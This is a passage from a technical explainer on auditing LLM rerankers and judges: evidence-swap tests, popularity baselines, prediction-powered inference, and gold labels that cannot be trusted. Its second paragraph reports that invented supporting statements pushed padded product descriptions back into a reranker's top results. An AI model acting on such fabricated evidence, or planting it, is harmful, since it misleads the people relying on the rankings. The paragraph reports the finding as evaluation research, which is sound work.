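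For a reranker, the test should swap evidence between candidates for the same query that have similar amounts of it. Otherwise the score may change only because one gene has 500 papers and the other has 5. Swapping the evidence for two opposite claims about the same gene is an even cleaner test, and should reverse their ranking.

However, a model can pass the swap test by following whatever the evidence says. In *GroundedGEO* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a reranker for product searches lowers a description's score if the evidence doesn't support its claims. When the reranker had perfect labels for which claims were supported, descriptions padded with unsupported claims reached the top three in 43% of cases, down from 65%. The researchers then added made-up statements confirming those claims, without changing the descriptions, and the rate returned to 65%. The reranker had responded to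 the evidence as intended, but it could not detect that the new evidence was invented. Swapping tests only whether a model depends on its evidence, so an audit set is still needed to check whether that evidence leads to correct answers.

### A baseline that knows only popularity

A simple model that uses only a candidate's popularity and the source of the vote serves as a baseline for the reranker. In the first table, popularity alone reaches an AUC of 0.68 on the papers' votes, so the larger model's 0.73 is an improvement of only 0.05.

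Source identity can be just as misleading when a test pools votes from different sources. Suppose papers support 80% of candidates, trials support 30%, and each supplies half of the votes. A model whose only input is the source of each vote would then have an AUC of 0.75. Testing within each source removes this effect.

A strong baseline doesn't prove that the reranker relies on popularity, and popularity can be a useful clue, since researchers may study some genes more because early findings about them were right. To check whether the reranker relies on it too much, the engineer can compare popular and obscure candidates in the audit set that the reranker scored similarly. If the popular ones are correct less often, the reranker gives popularity too much weight.

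A weak baseline can also be falsely reassuring. Shao built a dataset where a model without the evidence reached only 64% of the full model's accuracy, yet swapping the evidence made no difference. The full model was using some other pattern in the questions. A baseline can reveal only the shortcuts its designer thought to include, so it works best combined with the swap.

### Prediction-powered inference

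An audit set is small, while the reranker can score every candidate. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines the two. To estimate the share of candidates that are correct, it takes the average score of all N unlabeled candidates and corrects it by the average error on the n audited ones:

estimate = average score − average of (score − label) on the audit set

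Suppose the reranker's top choices for 10,000 queries have an average score of 0.86. In a random audit of 100 other top choices, the average score is 0.85 but only 78% are correct. The scores are too high by 0.07 on average, so the estimate is 0.86 − 0.07 = 0.79. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (score − label)/n + variance of the scores/N)

With many unlabeled candidates, the second term is close to zero. The correction works whatever causes the reranker's errors, including errors shared with its sources, as long as the audited candidates are a random sample of the same population and were not used in training.

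If the scores are poor, this interval can be wider than one based on the labels alone. A later version, PPI++, avoids this in large samples by giving the scores a weight, which can fall to zero. With the best weight, n labels and N candidates in total are worth about

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

labels on their own, where ρ is the correlation between score and label. For the earlier reranker with three kinds of evidence and an AUC of 0.81, ρ² is 0.33. An audit of 100 out of 10,000 candidates would then be worth about 149 labels. That is a useful saving, but far from a replacement for the audit. The saving is smaller still among top choices, because their scores are all similar and therefore say little about which ones are correct.

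Recent work applies PPI to language models' judgments, with gains of about this size. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) estimates how many of the top four results in a shopping search are relevant. Adding a language model's judgments on 60,000 queries to 30 human annotations reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points, about as much as increasing the number of annotations from 30 to 48 would. Adding judgments on only 3,000 queries worked almost as well.

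Divekar also compared three versions of a live search system, using 100 human labels and 8,400 machine judgments. Estimates from the machine judgments alone were too high for all three versions and could not distinguish between them. The corrected estimates identified one version as the best, and it then raised daily sales by about 4% in a randomized test with customers.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that, in machine translation, the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between human and automatic score differences. A squared correlation of 0.4 means about 40% fewer labels for the same precision. Because the correlation is squared, a metric that ranks everything backwards can save as many labels as a good one, so a large saving is not evidence that a reranker's order is right.

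*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives the best argument for correcting scores even when they appear reliable. In one simulated example, a judge that favored long answers compared two versions of a tool for practicing job interviews, one of which wrote shorter feedback. That version was really better by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge scored it 0.08 points lower, even though the judge's agreement with human scores was high (0.83 out of 1). Correcting the judge's scores with 15 human labels per version put the version with shorter feedback ahead by 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

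Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system being compared and sets 15 as the minimum. In the simulations, using a judge with a ρ² of 0.4 was equivalent to having about 1.5 times as many labels, while a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 was hardly worth using. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of gold labels a larger audit needs to detect a given effect.

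PPI corrects an average but does not change the order of the candidates. It could give an accurate overall figure for the whole list even if the reranker puts popular misconceptions first. Applying PPI to each score band can show whether the share of correct candidates rises with the score.

### Correcting with s and f instead

The audit set can also supply s and f for the formula that turns support rates into rates of correctness. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the formula's estimate remains unbiased when the share of correct candidates differs between the audit set and the full list, as long as s and f are the same in both. Ordinary PPI can be biased when the shares differ.

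The method often needs more labels than it seems to. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide, for a judge with s = 0.9 and f = 0.3. But in that example the judge supports 30% of the answers, the rate expected if none are correct, and the interval is narrower because it can't extend below zero. If half the answers were correct, the same formula would give about ±9 points with 200 labels. Using those labels directly, without the judge, would give ±7 points.

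The same thing can happen when a user tests whether a system is good enough. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, derive a test that combines many noisy judgments with a small human-labeled set. Suppose a user wants to be confident that fewer than 25% of the reranker's choices are wrong, and has 100 gold labels and 10,000 votes from a source with s = 0.8 and f = 0.3. At an error rate of exactly 25%, the source would refute 32.5% of the choices. After allowing for the uncertainty in s and f, the test requires a refutation rate below about 26%, which corresponds to an error rate of only 11%. With the 100 labels alone, the reranker would pass if no more than 17 of the labeled choices were wrong. Feng and colleagues work out when the noisy votes help, which requires a more accurate source than this one.

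The rates may not be stable either. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had one language model grade biology answers from two others. The gap between s and f was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. Using one set of rates for both models can make the worse one look better, and in one of Fiedler's comparisons it did so with apparent confidence. Two rerankers also choose different candidates, and a source's error rates may differ between the two sets, so each reranker's choices need their own audit labels.

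### When nobody can supply trusted labels

The audit depends on its labels being right, and some so-called gold labels are only another consensus. Cheng and colleagues mention a dataset of skin lesions in which biopsies confirm the malignant cases, but the benign labels rest on agreement among physicians. If the physicians miss the same kind of cancer that the reranker's sources miss, the audit will count the shared mistake as correct.

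A large audit can also fail to test whether the labels are correct. In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), three reviewers checked 400 randomly chosen pairs of cases, but they were told to assume that the original labels were correct, so they could find faults in how the pairs were made but not in the labels. Auditors need to establish correctness independently, preferably before they see the reranker's score or the sources' votes.

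Asking the reranker how well it performs can't replace checking it against known answers. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?* that rerankers were severely overconfident when they rated their own rankings. Consistency across repeated rankings was a better guide, but a reranker can make the same mistake every time. Using the same language model to rank and to evaluate can also inflate the results, a problem that *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) calls "circularity".

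Later outcomes can sometimes serve as labels, such as whether a drug succeeds or whether customers buy more after a change to a search engine, as in Divekar's test. This assumes that the outcomes depend mainly on whether the candidate was correct. But a drug based on a true claim may fail because it is toxic, and people can buy more without getting more relevant results. Outcomes also exist only for the candidates that somebody chose to pursue. Recording the reranker's scores before the outcomes are known at least prevents leakage, and including some low-scoring candidates in the trials would reduce the selection problem.

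Engineers can also construct problems with known answers. *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization* (2026) includes 90 pairs of cases about medical research data. The cases in each pair differ in one decisive piece of evidence, so the pair's construction determines how the answer should change. For a gene reranker, an engineer could simulate a disease with known causes, generate imperfect studies of it, and copy some of the false findings into many simulated papers. A reranker that ranks those findings first has a serious fault, but one that passes this test may still fail on real papers, because the simulation contains only the kinds of shared error its designer included.

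The remaining option is to test the reranker on easier cases, such as diseases whose causes are well understood or proofs short enough to check. This assumes that the sources and the reranker make the same kinds of mistakes on hard cases as on easy ones. The engineer can test part of that assumption by sorting the known cases by difficulty. If accuracy falls from 95% on the easiest third to 85% on the middle third and 70% on the hardest, the engineer has little reason to expect even 70% on cases nobody can yet solve.
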